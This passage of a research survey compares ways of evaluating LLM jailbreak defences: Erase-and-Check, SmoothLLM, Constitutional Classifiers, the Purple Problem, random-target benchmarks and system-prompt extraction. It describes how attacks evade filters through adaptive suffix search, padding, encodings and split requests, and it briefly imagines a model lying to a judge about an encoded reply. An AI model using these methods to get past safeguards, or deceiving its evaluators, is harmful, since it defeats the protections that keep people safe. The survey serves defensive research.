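The inequality holds for every suffix S of up to d tokens. The proof does not depend on how the attacker found S, which could come from GCG with a target string, from a search guided by a judge, or from a person typing at random.

The attacker can't defeat Erase-and-Check by targeting its filter either. Kumar and colleagues modified GCG to make the filter's "safe" verdict more likely, an objective with no target string, and 12 added tokens were enough to reduce the detection rate of the filter on its own to zero. Erase-and-Check also runs the filter on a version of the prompt with those tokens deleted, so they can't affect that verdict.

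Because of the inequality, an evaluator can measure the guaranteed detection rate without any attacks, by running the filter on ordinary harmful requests. A filter built from Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, so the defence will reject at least about 92% of them with any suffix up to the set length. A smaller classifier, DistilBERT, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. But that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, and the test requests came from the same dataset as the training requests.

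The guarantee has three conditions, which differ in how far the provider controls them.

- The suffix has at most d tokens. A provider can't see where a request ends and a suffix begins, but it can set d as large as the prompt allows, at the cost of one filter run per deleted token.
- The filter recognises the bare request. A provider can measure this on known requests and improve the filter, but the attacker can look for a request that it misses.
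- The prompt contains the request unchanged. This is entirely up to the attacker, who can paraphrase the request, encode it or spread it over several turns.

Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work. Role-play prompts often make such changes, which fits the results of Pratap and colleagues' audit. These conditions still give a definite boundary, because anyone who has the request and the prompt can check whether the guarantee covers the prompt without knowing what the attacker was optimising.

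Two extensions allow the attacker to put the extra tokens elsewhere. With insertion, the tokens form one block anywhere in the prompt, and the defence has to try deleting each possible block. With infusion, the attacker scatters them, so the defence has to try deleting each possible subset. For a 30-token prompt that includes up to six added tokens, the filter must check 7 versions of the prompt if the tokens can only be a suffix, 166 if they can form a block anywhere and 768,212 if they can be scattered. With DistilBERT, the infusion defence took 28 seconds per prompt at six tokens, compared with 0.01 seconds with no deletions.

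Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt by mistake, since a single flag is enough to reject it. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 filter let through 97% of harmless prompts. ChatGPT wrote these prompts as questions averaging about 15 tokens, so the rate may be lower on real traffic.

Kumar and colleagues also propose faster versions of their defence, including RandEC, which checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. RandEC detected over 90% of attacks while checking 30% of the shortened prompts, but it loses the guarantee because the sample may leave out the prompt that contains only the request. The attack prompts were also optimised against the filter alone, so the test doesn't measure how RandEC would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

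### A guarantee that depends on how fragile the suffix is

SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the replies. Robey and colleagues give a formula for the probability that this defence succeeds. The formula assumes that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working exactly when k or more of its characters change. With k = 2, the suffix still works after one character changes but always fails after two or more.

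Let m be the length of the prompt in characters, m_S the length of the suffix and M the number of characters that SmoothLLM alters. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If every alteration really changes the character, the probability α that one copy breaks the suffix is:

α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S

Each term is the probability that exactly i of the altered characters fall inside the suffix. Take a prompt of 100 characters that ends in a 20-character suffix, with 10 characters altered and k = 2. On average two alterations fall in the suffix, but the number varies:

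- none fall in the suffix with probability 9.5%
- exactly one does with probability 26.8%
- two or more do with probability 63.7%

One copy breaks the suffix about 64% of the time. The figure drops to about 63% because SmoothLLM draws each replacement at random from 100 characters and occasionally draws the character that was already there.

The formula in the June 2024 version of Robey and colleagues' paper mistakenly has C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), and gives about 10% for this example. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025), which re-examines the guarantee, gives the correct term.

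The vote comes next. SmoothLLM returns a harmless reply if at least half of the N copies fail to produce a jailbreak, so the defence succeeds with probability:

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, this probability is about 89%. Five-to-five ties, which count as successes for the defence, account for 17 of those percentage points. With eleven copies, ties are impossible and the probability drops to 83%.

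The table repeats the calculation, in percent, for a slightly sturdier suffix that survives two altered characters instead of one.

| Suffix stops working after | One copy | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 altered characters | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| 3 altered characters | 32 | 18 | 7 |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so more copies help the defender when α is above one half and help the attacker when it is well below one half. If the attack can tolerate one more altered character, the guarantee therefore falls from 89% to 18%. The defender could alter more characters, but this makes ordinary prompts harder for the model to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and only 5% of characters altered.

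The value of k depends on the string the attacker sends, and the provider can't require a fragile one. Robey and colleagues based the assumption on GCG suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2, which rarely worked once 10% of their characters had been replaced. GCG's usual objective doesn't reward a suffix for surviving such changes, so an attacker who optimised for survival might find sturdier suffixes. Robey and colleagues tried an adapted GCG that didn't find any, but one failed search doesn't rule them out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the proof, keeps the same assumption.

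Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption with prompts from GCG and PAIR on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate declined gradually as more characters changed and never reached a point where it dropped to zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with random replacements, they fitted this curve:

ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

By this curve, about 15% of attacks still succeed after two changes and about 4% after six, and the rate levels off at 1.3%. The paper therefore replaces the strict assumption with a looser one, under which an altered suffix may still succeed with probability up to ε once k or more characters have changed. The lower bound on α becomes (1 − ε) times the original sum. With ε = 15%, the result of the worked example drops from 64% to 54% with one copy and from 89% to 72% with ten.

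In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's formula, the guaranteed success rate is highest when ε is zero. The original, strict assumption therefore makes the defence look better than it is, although they call it "overly conservative".

Their version describes known attacks more accurately, but an evaluator has to estimate ε from a sample of attack prompts, and the estimate is valid only for similar attacks. In their example, a company gets a 95% guarantee against GCG-style attacks, and they note that PAIR's prompts would require a higher k. Their threat model also excludes an attacker who adapts the suffix to the altered copies. If another objective produces suffixes that are harder to break, the ε measured on GCG no longer applies. An assumption about fragility can thus limit the attacker's objective indirectly, even though it contains no target string.

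SmoothLLM may still help against attacks its guarantee doesn't cover. PAIR rewrites the whole request instead of adding a suffix, yet Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. That result comes only from testing, so an attack adapted to SmoothLLM could overturn it.

Erase-and-Check rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one of its shortened versions. Kumar and colleagues compared this with a voting version of their defence, which rejects a prompt only if the filter flags most of the shortened versions. Even in the best case, voting could guarantee protection only against suffixes with at most half as many tokens as the defence deletes. The defence can rely on a single flag because attackers gain nothing by making a harmless prompt look harmful. In image classification, by contrast, an attacker may want to push the answer in any direction,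 so a defender can't favour one label.

### One prompt for many requests

A developer can also limit the attacker's goal by claiming only that no universal prompt exists. The reason for this limit is that some harmful projects take many steps. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need answers to a long series of questions, so a single prompt that unlocks all of them is far more useful than one that works once. If a jailbreak takes five hours to find, an attacker with ten questions would need five hours to find a universal one, or fifty to find a separate one for each question.

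Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) are the best-known defence with this aim. Language models use written rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden to generate training examples for two classifiers. One screens prompts and the other screens the reply as the model writes it.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Nobody found a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, which the full reward required. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

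Anthropic then opened a public demonstration with eight questions in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a fully universal jailbreak. The first test, despite its 3,000 hours, had therefore given only an upper bound on robustness, as any failed attack does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that examines each reply together with its prompt and takes much less compute to run. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

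These tests left participants free to choose their methods and objectives. An attack's success depended on the answers it produced, so a reply that opened with "Sure, here is" but gave nothing useful earned no credit. The claim is also easy to refute, because anyone with a candidate prompt can try it on every question and compare the replies.

But requiring a universal jailbreak excludes attackers who use a different prompt for each question, as some of those who passed all eight levels of the demonstration did. Even a defence that fails very often can pass a universality test. Suppose attackers can get an answer to each of ten questions 80% of the time with a tailored prompt, and that these successes are independent. They would get all ten answers only 11% of the time, and might never find a single prompt that works for all of them.

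A single answer can also be enough to enable harm, for example when an attacker already knows nine steps of a process and lacks only the tenth. For such cases, an evaluator needs to measure the success rate for each question against attackers who may change their prompt from one question to the next.

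## What can be learned from a test that forbids one exact word or string?

Most tests of jailbreak defences need a judge to decide whether a reply is harmful, and judges' errors make the results less reliable. An evaluator can avoid those errors by forbidding something a computer can check exactly, such as a single word. It is then clear whether an attack succeeded, but harder to tell whether a similar attack would produce harmful replies.

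### Definition and enforcement

In the Purple Problem, a test from *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024), a reply is unsafe if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital letter, and safe otherwise.

A test that forbids one exact word or string uses a deliberately trivial rule to separate two stages of a defence. A developer first has to define which replies are unsafe, through written rules or human-labelled examples, and then enforce that definition by fine-tuning the model or filtering its prompts or replies.

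Let D* be the set of replies that really are unsafe, and D the set that the developer's definition covers. If the model gives a reply that is in D* but not in D, the definition has a gap, whereas if it gives a reply in D, enforcement has failed. Nobody can write out D* for harmful content in general, so an evaluator who finds a jailbreak often can't tell whether the definition or the enforcement failed. In the Purple Problem, D equals D*, so every unsafe reply is a failure of enforcement.

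### The defences against one word

Kim and colleagues tested three open models with 7 billion parameters: a version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, Vicuna, and the chat version of Llama 2. They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions on 17 topics, meant to elicit the word, and kept 285 of them for the final test. Without a defence, the models used the word in 85% to 89% of their replies to ordinary test questions.

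The first defence was fine-tuning with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies to the same question, here the reply without the word. A computer could check every reply for the word, so the labels contained no mistakes. After DPO, none of the three models used the word on the test questions. Training continued well after the models' preference for the safe replies had levelled off, and a tenth of the data would have been enough for the same result. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain the results that follow.

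For each model, the researchers ran GCG on ten training questions at once to find one suffix that would make every reply begin with "Purple". When they added these suffixes to the test questions, the word appeared in at least 96.5% of replies.

They then tried adversarial training, adding GCG suffixes to half of the training prompts. The retrained models never used the forbidden word when given ten new suffixes made against the models before retraining. But when the researchers ran GCG against the retrained models themselves, the attack worked again. Llama 2 at first seemed to resist even this attack, until they changed how the attack formatted the prompt. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they could have wrongly reported that the model was robust.

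They also placed three input defences in front of the models fine-tuned with DPO. The first had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, the second began the prompt with four examples of the model refusing questions about purple things, and the third was a perplexity filter. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the forbidden word. The figure before each arrow is for an attack that ignored the defence, and the figure after it is for an attack aimed at the defence. For fine-tuning, the first figure is for ordinary questions.

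| Defence | Llama | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 0 → 98.9 | 0 → 96.5 | 0 → 100 |
| Adversarial training | 0 → 91.3 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 92.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 0 → 89.8 | 0 → 62.5 | 0.4 → 82.1 |
| Examples of refusals | 100 → 100 | 0 → 93.3 | 98.2 → 100 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 → 100 | 0 → 93.3 | 0 → 75.8 |

The adapted attacks on the input defences were simple. One got the paraphrasing model to copy the suffix unchanged. Another surrounded the suffix with so much predictable text that the whole prompt looked more ordinary than a real question. A filter that scores short windows of text, like the one Boreiko and colleagues designed, would be harder to evade with padding, because the extra text can't lower the score of the windows that contain the suffix.

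The defences did make the search longer. On the Llama model, GCG needed at least five times as many steps after fine-tuning as before it, and 23 times as many after adversarial training. That is a real obstacle to an attacker, but not a large one for a defence that only had to suppress a single word.

The target string in this test is itself a violation, unlike an affirmative prefix, so a low GCG loss means the attack has worked. At a loss of 0.1, the model uses the word at least 90% of the time.

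### Why an output filter is perfect here

A program that searches the finished reply for "purple" and rejects it if the word appears will never make a mistake. No prompt can get the word past it, because it checks only the reply. Kim and colleagues propose rejection sampling, in which the system draws new replies until one passes. This adds computation and delay. If an attack puts the word into 90% of replies, the system needs ten samples on average. It also can't show the user a reply while the model is still writing it. Fine-tuning can reduce the added computation and delay by making rejections rarer.

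They conclude from this that if an output filter enforces any good definition perfectly, the unsolved problem is the definition, and researchers should work on that instead of inventing new ways to enforce it. They also point out that several early jailbreak benchmarks had a definition as easy to check as theirs, because those benchmarks counted a reply as a jailbreak if it lacked phrases like "I'm sorry". A filter that required such a phrase in every reply would have scored perfectly on them.

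The abstract of the 2024 workshop version, retitled *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem*, no longer recommends work on definitions over work on enforcement. It reports that all existing fine-tuning and input defences fail under adaptive attacks and increasing compute, casts doubt on whether enforcement can be robust for more complicated definitions, and proposes the word "purple" as a testbed for enforcement methods.

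The later claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments only compare ways of enforcing one perfect definition. The original recommendation also assumes that somebody who has a good definition can check replies against it without error. That is possible when the definition is a single forbidden word, but a definition such as "useful help with a weapon" requires a judgement about every reply, and if a language model makes that judgement, an attacker can try to fool it.

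### A narrow rule about meaning

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studies a definition of this second kind. The goal is to stop a model from helping anyone make a bomb while preserving all its other abilities. Although the rule covers a single topic, a word filter can't enforce it.

They also counted a reply as harmful enough to break the rule only if it contained accurate technical detail well beyond an encyclopaedia's general description, the prompt did not already include that detail, and a middle-school pupil could act on the result. The researchers judged the replies themselves, with at least two agreeing on borderline cases. Because reading is slow, they sometimes inspected only a sample of suspicious replies, so some of their success rates are lower bounds.

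Wang and colleagues refused to use an automated judge for the same reason that Kim and colleagues recommend an output filter. Any program that scores the replies could also filter them, which would make the defence perfect by construction. Kim and colleagues treat such a filter as a baseline that other defences ought to beat, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the benchmark. The two views are compatible, because the filter solves the problem when the program is the definition of harm, as with "purple", but gets a perfect score without solving it when the program only approximates what people mean by harm.

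The attacker in this study could read the instructions given to the model and to any classifier and see the probabilities of likely next words, but had no access to the weights. Each attack could use up to $2,000 worth of queries.

Wang and colleagues first tested seven commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. A collection of 321 existing jailbreaks worked only on the two versions of GPT-3.5, and at most 6.5% of the time. PAIR, an automated attack, succeeded at most 2.1% of the time on any model. But a short hand-written request with an innocuous framing drew forbidden detail from every model, in two to ten of ten replies. Someone who had run only PAIR and the existing jailbreaks would have thought most of these models close to safe.

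Adversarial training had the same weakness. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 on 3,725 known attacks. The old jailbreaks failed against all three, as did PAIR, whose prompts resemble the training examples. The hand-written request succeeded against all three, in 10%, 50% and 60% of replies. A random search for a suffix also broke two of them.

An attack's raw success rate against a classifier that screens the reply, or the reply together with the prompt, would depend on how strict the classifier is. Wang and colleagues therefore set each classifier strict enough to catch every successful jailbreak and measured the share of ordinary requests it then refused. They called a classifier broken if it refused more than 5%. Text written to mislead the classifier about what it was reading broke all five existing classifiers, which then refused between 31% and 100% of ordinary requests.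 The 100% figure came from the classifier built on GPT-4o, the most capable model of the five, which had withstood the other attacks tried on it. The researchers concluded that greater capability had brought a new weakness.

Their own classifier reads the whole exchange and reasons through a checklist before deciding. In a public challenge, participants found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used those attacks to improve the classifier. The final version missed one of the 321 old jailbreaks. Because it had no adjustable threshold, they had to record this miss as a 100% refusal rate. That figure exaggerates the weakness if the question is how often the defence fails, but it is fair if the claim is that no permitted prompt works, because an attacker who has found a working prompt can keep using it.

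These results weaken the original argument for definitions. Wang and colleagues had a detailed written definition that people could apply fairly consistently, yet every automated way of enforcing it failed in some cases. But their best defence was still a classifier that read the reply, which supports Kim and colleagues' view that checking the output leaves the attacker fewer openings than fine-tuning or screening prompts.

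### The case for targets that a computer can check

Schwinn and colleagues recommend simpler tests for academic research, to separate the question of what a model ought to refuse from the question of whether an attacker can change what it does. A normal evaluation mixes the two. It needs a varied set of harmful requests, an objective for the attack to optimise and a judge for the replies, and changing any of these can alter the measured robustness. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may change it between two studies.

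Such an evaluation counts some differences in design as weaknesses. One existing benchmark treats copying copyrighted text as a security failure, although some models will do it for anyone who asks, without any attack. Schwinn and colleagues would test each kind of harm separately, beginning with kinds that are easy to recognise. It is far easier, for example, to tell whether a reply contains a slur than whether it is harmful. Researchers would also have to read a smaller amount of toxic material.

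They would also score attack algorithms directly on how well each optimises a stated objective, such as the probability of an affirmative opening. That objective misleads evaluators who use it to measure robustness, but it is suitable here because the test measures how well the algorithm searches. If one algorithm makes a given text more likely than another does with the same amount of computation, it is the better search algorithm, however useful the text is to an attacker.

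Their most useful suggestion is to fine-tune a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input. The researchers know that a working prompt exists because they put it there, so if an attack fails, the search must have missed it. With an ordinary model, a failed attack could also mean that no working prompt exists.

### Random targets

*Claudini* (2026), a paper in which AI agents write and improve attack algorithms, uses a benchmark with some of these advantages. Each target is ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, excluding special control tokens. The algorithm chooses every token of a short prompt. Every algorithm gets the same amount of computation, and its score is its average loss on the target, so the benchmark needs no judge.

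Random targets remove a confounding factor. A model is already inclined to write "Sure, here is" in many situations, and an algorithm might reach a low loss by exploiting that inclination. A random sequence has no meaning or pattern to exploit, so a low loss has to come from the search. The researchers also knew the targets were reachable, because the prompt was long enough to contain an instruction to repeat the target.

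Researchers compared 33 published algorithms with new ones written by AI agents, mostly by recombining the published ones. The agents practised on five targets, and the researchers then tested the algorithms on targets the agents had not seen. One strong published algorithm, after 100 rounds of automatic tuning, reached an average loss of 1.70 on the practice targets and 2.45 on the new ones. The best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 and 0.26. Across the published algorithms, further tuning kept lowering the loss on the practice targets, but the loss on separate validation targets stalled. Exact targets therefore don't prevent overfitting, and an evaluator still needs some that the attack's designer never saw.

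The gains carried over to other models. Claude's best algorithm was developed on three models, and it also led a ranking that included two others. The researchers then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, which its developers had trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input data. The attacker had to make it answer with the word "Hacked" instead of doing the user's task. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best new algorithms succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 82% for the best tuned older algorithm. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the two leading agents' algorithms reached 92% and 84%.

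This is good evidence that a search algorithm that does well on meaningless strings will also do well at making a different, hardened model output a chosen word. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because "Hacked" is itself an exact string, so in both tasks the attack succeeds when the model outputs the target. Zhu and colleagues found that a lower loss on an affirmative prefix did not bring more harmful replies, and nothing in the random-target results contradicts that. One agent also achieved the lowest loss of all by a shortcut, building the target into the starting prompt, and its algorithm then did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the best tuned older one.

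### What a forbidden string leaves out

When asked what colour red and blue make, one of the models that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned to avoid the word "purple" replied that the result is a colour intermediate between the two. The reply follows the rule, but the person asking still learns the answer.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which forbid a pattern of characters, from semantic rules, which forbid a meaning. A computer can check a syntactic rule exactly, but a forbidden meaning survives translation, paraphrase and encoding. For example, a model that shifts each letter of "purple" forward by one writes "qvsqmf", which passes a filter for "purple" but can be read by anyone who knows the shift.

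They turn this into a proof about filters that see only the reply. Suppose a user may ask for any reversible encoding, the model can carry it out, and the filter doesn't know which one the user chose. A filter that enforces a rule about meaning must then block an encoded text whenever it would block the original.

1. Assume the filter permits some replies and forbids others.
2. Take a permitted reply a and a forbidden reply b. Some reversible encoding turns b into a, for instance one that swaps the two and leaves all other texts alone.
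3. The reply a may therefore be b in disguise, so the filter has to forbid a.
4. The same holds for every permitted reply, so the filter must forbid everything or give up the rule.

This is a worst-case result. An attacker using the swap in step 2 would need to know b beforehand, so a practical attack needs an encoding that works on text the attacker hasn't seen, such as a cipher. Models of 2023 often made mistakes when applying complicated encodings, though Glukhov and colleagues expected models with access to code tools to do better. The strict proof also doesn't cover detectors that use the model's activations, or filters that check the prompt along with the reply and might detect the request for an encoding.

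Reading the prompt doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because a user can describe the encoding as a program. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program does. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but malware detection shows that the problem is hard in practice too.

Attackers can also divide a forbidden whole into permitted parts, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. A user might ask for several ordinary pieces of software in separate conversations and assemble them into something malicious. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would never have the whole program to examine. The danger is limited because the user must already know how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, a model that supplies only single letters gives no help, because the user must already know the text to put them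 in order.

An encoded reply can fool human judges as well as programs. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model replies in a code the judge doesn't know and, when the judge asks for help, insists the text is gibberish. They could not produce such a case, but they consider the possibility a flaw in their definition of success.

A test that forbids one string also can't show whether the model contributed anything. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that optimise for one specific string from their definition of a jailbreak, because even a model with random weights might be vulnerable to them. Making a model write "purple" proves that the attacker can control its output, but not that the model would supply correct and usable harmful detail. They accept that control alone matters in other settings, such as when an AI system administrator must never issue a command that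 deletes the company's data. In that case the string is the harm, or very nearly, so an exact test measures the right thing.

Schwinn and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own proposal. Image classifier defences that resisted small pixel changes often failed against simple colour changes or a sticker placed in the scene. Putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models of the time. People discovered that weakness by working on the real problem, and automated attacks had not revealed it.

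### How far each result carries

A defence that fails to block an exact word may still block harmful requests. In the Purple Problem, the attacker can optimise for exactly what counts as success, which attackers seeking harmful help can't do. The violation is also complete after one word. A defence that interrupts the model partway through a reply, such as circuit breakers, may act too late to stop "Purple" but still interrupt the model before it finishes several paragraphs of instructions. Kim and colleagues did not test such defences.

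Success implies even less. The word filter has a perfect record on the Purple Problem and no value against anything else.

| Test | A successful attack establishes | The test can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden word | This defence failed to enforce an exact rule on this model | Whether it stops harmful meaning in other words |
| Random target strings | This algorithm can steer the model to text it had no reason to write | Whether the algorithm draws useful harmful replies |
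| One narrow harm, judged by people | The model gave real help on that topic | How the defence does on other topics |
| Many harms, scored by an automated judge | The judge rated some replies as harmful | Whether those replies would help anyone, unless people check them |

In the Purple Problem, adversarial training on a fixed set of suffixes produced a perfect score against new suffixes made for the earlier model, but failed almost completely against suffixes made for the retrained model. Because the method failed even when the developer knew exactly what to forbid, an evaluator has good reason to doubt a near-zero attack success rate for harmful requests if the developer used the same kind of training and tested only against suffixes made for the earlier model.

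String tests can also help to check an attack before it is used to test a defence. An evaluator can run the attack on a model with a planted trigger, or on a random target string that some prompt is known to produce. If the attack can't find a prompt known to exist, its failure to get a harmful reply from a defended model is very weak evidence that the defence works.

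## Does it count as a jailbreak if the attacker already has the text?

Suppose an evaluator counts an attack as successful whenever the model outputs a certain string T. The attacker can then write T into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. If the model complies, the evaluator records a success, even though the attacker already had the text. Whether this is a jailbreak depends on what the attacker wanted. The repeated text doesn't help someone who needed instructions for a dangerous activity, but someone who wanted a screenshot of a well-known chatbot making a threat may have got one.

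Search algorithms can also end up relying on repetition. In the random-target test in *Claudini*, a fifteen-token prompt has room for the ten-token target and a short request to repeat it. One agent, GPT-5.5, built the target into its prompt within its first eight attempts. The researchers left that result out of their main comparison because it didn't measure how well the algorithm searches.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, had the same problem. They trained a language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model output a given text y. The reward was the log-probability of y, and in some runs the investigator learned to write mostly requests to repeat y. They then trained further investigators with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written:

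score(x) = log p(y | x) − λ · log q(x | y)

Here x is the prompt, q(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would write x for the target y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test on ordinary web text, the second investigator wrote more varied but less effective prompts. The average log-probability of the target fell from −0.92 to −1.41, but rose to −1.02 with the fourth investigator. So repetition is not the only way to elicit a chosen text. But the penalty only rewards prompts that differ from earlier ones and doesn't check whether a new prompt contains the target. One of the later jailbreak prompts in the paper still quoted the affirmative opening the model was supposed to produce.

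### The adversarial compression ratio

A model has memorised a text if it stores the text in its weights, which can matter in copyright disputes. One older definition counts a passage of the training data as memorised if any prompt makes the model output it exactly. That definition could cover every passage, because a prompt can include the passage and ask the model to repeat it. Researchers who study memorisation therefore needed a more precise rule.

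Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, compare lengths instead. For a model M and a text y, both lengths in tokens, their adversarial compression ratio is:

ACR(M, y) = length of y / length of the shortest prompt that makes M output exactly y

They count y as memorised if the ratio is above 1, meaning the prompt is shorter than the text. They argue that the model must then have supplied the rest from its weights.

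If an attacker makes up a 40-token threat and puts a five-token instruction before it, the prompt is 45 tokens long, and the ratio of text length to prompt length is 40/45, or about 0.89. For a 400-token text, the ratio would be 400/405, or about 0.99. A prompt that quotes the whole text is always longer than the text, so repetition alone can never bring the ratio above 1. In the *Claudini* task, a prompt that uses all fifteen tokens gives a ratio of 10/15, or about 0.67.

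If six tokens are enough to make the model output a 30-token line from a famous speech, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 30/6 = 5, so the line counts as memorised. The six tokens can identify the line, but they are too few to contain its full text.

Nobody can try every prompt, so Schwarzschild and colleagues search with GCG. They start with a five-token prompt, remove a token after each success and add five after each failure. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound. Even if the search finds no prompt shorter than the text, the model may still have memorised the text.

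They tested the measure on Pythia 1.4B, a small open model with public training data. For 100 random token strings, and for news sentences published after the model's training, the search never found a prompt shorter than the text. For 100 famous quotes, the ratio of text length to prompt length averaged 1.17, and 47% of the quotes had a ratio above 1. A search algorithm that doesn't use gradients gave the same pattern. The study mostly covers small models that are now old, because the researchers didn't have the weights or training data of the leading ones.

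### Applying the ratio to jailbreaks

A memorisation test checks whether a model stores a known passage, but a jailbreak test rarely has a single correct answer. If an evaluator chose one reference answer and measured its ratio, a model that freely gave the same instructions in other words could still score below 1. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotes, the average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68. They wanted this sensitivity to wording in a test of exact memorisation, but it would be a serious fault in a test for harmful help.

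The ratio also measures length, which has little to do with how much a reply helps. A 500-token role-play prompt that draws out the one 50-token step an attacker lacked has a ratio of only 0.1, although the attack worked. A short request to count from 1 to 1,000 has a high ratio, although the model has not memorised the text it produces. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention this case but leave it out of scope because they are mainly concerned with creative works. For jailbreaks it can't be left out, because almost any short question with a long answer has a high ratio, whether or not the answer is harmful.

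A ratio above 1 is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak. Jailbreak evaluations can still use the principle behind the ratio, that text already in the prompt should not be credited to the model.

### Four attackers

How far that principle applies depends on the attacker's goal. The table compares four attackers.

| What the attacker wants | Can the attacker write the target down? | Is an exact-string objective realistic? | What a defence must stop |
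|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions they lack | No, only an opening such as "Sure, here is" | No | Any reply that supplies the missing instructions |
| A model seen saying a text | Yes | Yes | The text, even if the prompt contained it |
| A secret | No, though the evaluator can | Only with substitute secrets | Any reply that reveals the secret, even in part or in code |
| A fixed action | Yes | Often | The action, however the attacker triggers it |

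Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) cover a similarly wide range of goals in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*. Their success rates are outdated because they ran GCG mostly against a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but the goals are still relevant.

An attacker who wants instructions they lack can't optimise for the full answer, because they don't have it. Optimising to avoid known refusals isn't a reliable substitute. When Geiping and colleagues optimised against a list of refusal phrases, Llama 2 often refused in mock-Shakespearean English, which satisfied the objective but gave the attacker nothing. A reply that mostly repeats the prompt might still help this attacker, although pure repetition wouldn't. For example, someone could paste in a faulty set of instructions and ask for corrections. Nearly all of the reply would be their own text, but the one corrected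 line could be the part that matters.

AdvBench's harmful strings fit an attacker who already has a text and wants a model to be seen saying it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues obtained 98.8% of these strings from Llama 3.1 8B, with 25 attempts per string. The same prompts obtained 11.9% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 10% from GPT-4o, both closed models from 2024. Getting a model to repeat a supplied text can count as success here, because the attacker can crop the request out of the screenshot. If the model objects after producing the text, the attack has already succeeded. Geiping and colleagues found that some models swore on command and then complained about the language.

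A screenshot is easy to forge without a model, so getting a model to repeat text the attacker already has probably matters most where the output appears publicly under a company's name, as with an automated social-media account. A developer could block all repetition of offensive text, but then the model couldn't translate a threatening letter for its recipient. The developer has to decide whether repeated text counts as a violation and should state the decision in the threat model.

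**A secret.** Companies often keep a chatbot's system prompt secret, because a competitor could use it to copy the product. An attacker can't optimise for a text they have never seen, but they can practise on system prompts they do have. Geiping and colleagues optimised one attack text across a collection of known system prompts, and the target in each case was the prompt itself:

minimise the average of −log p(s | s, attack) over known system prompts s

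They then tried the attack on unseen system prompts. In one example, the replies contained an average of 90.4% of the hidden text, although the model had been told never to reveal it. The figure fell to 54.7% when the attack also had to make the model email the text to the attacker.

When a model reveals its system prompt, it only repeats part of its input, and if the system prompt counts as input, the compression ratio is below 1. This is still a leak, because the text belongs to the developer and the attacker didn't have it. So an evaluator who excludes repetition should exclude only text that the attacker supplied.

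A model's weights can also contain secrets, such as memorised private data. An evaluator who has the data can check for this with the compression ratio, but the search for a short prompt uses the secret as its target. A short prompt is therefore good evidence that the model stores the secret, but not that someone without the secret could find the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues also report a test closer to a real attack, on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Attacks that forced only an affirmative opening, with no information about the answers, still extracted 50% of the Harry Potter material, compared with 57% before that training.

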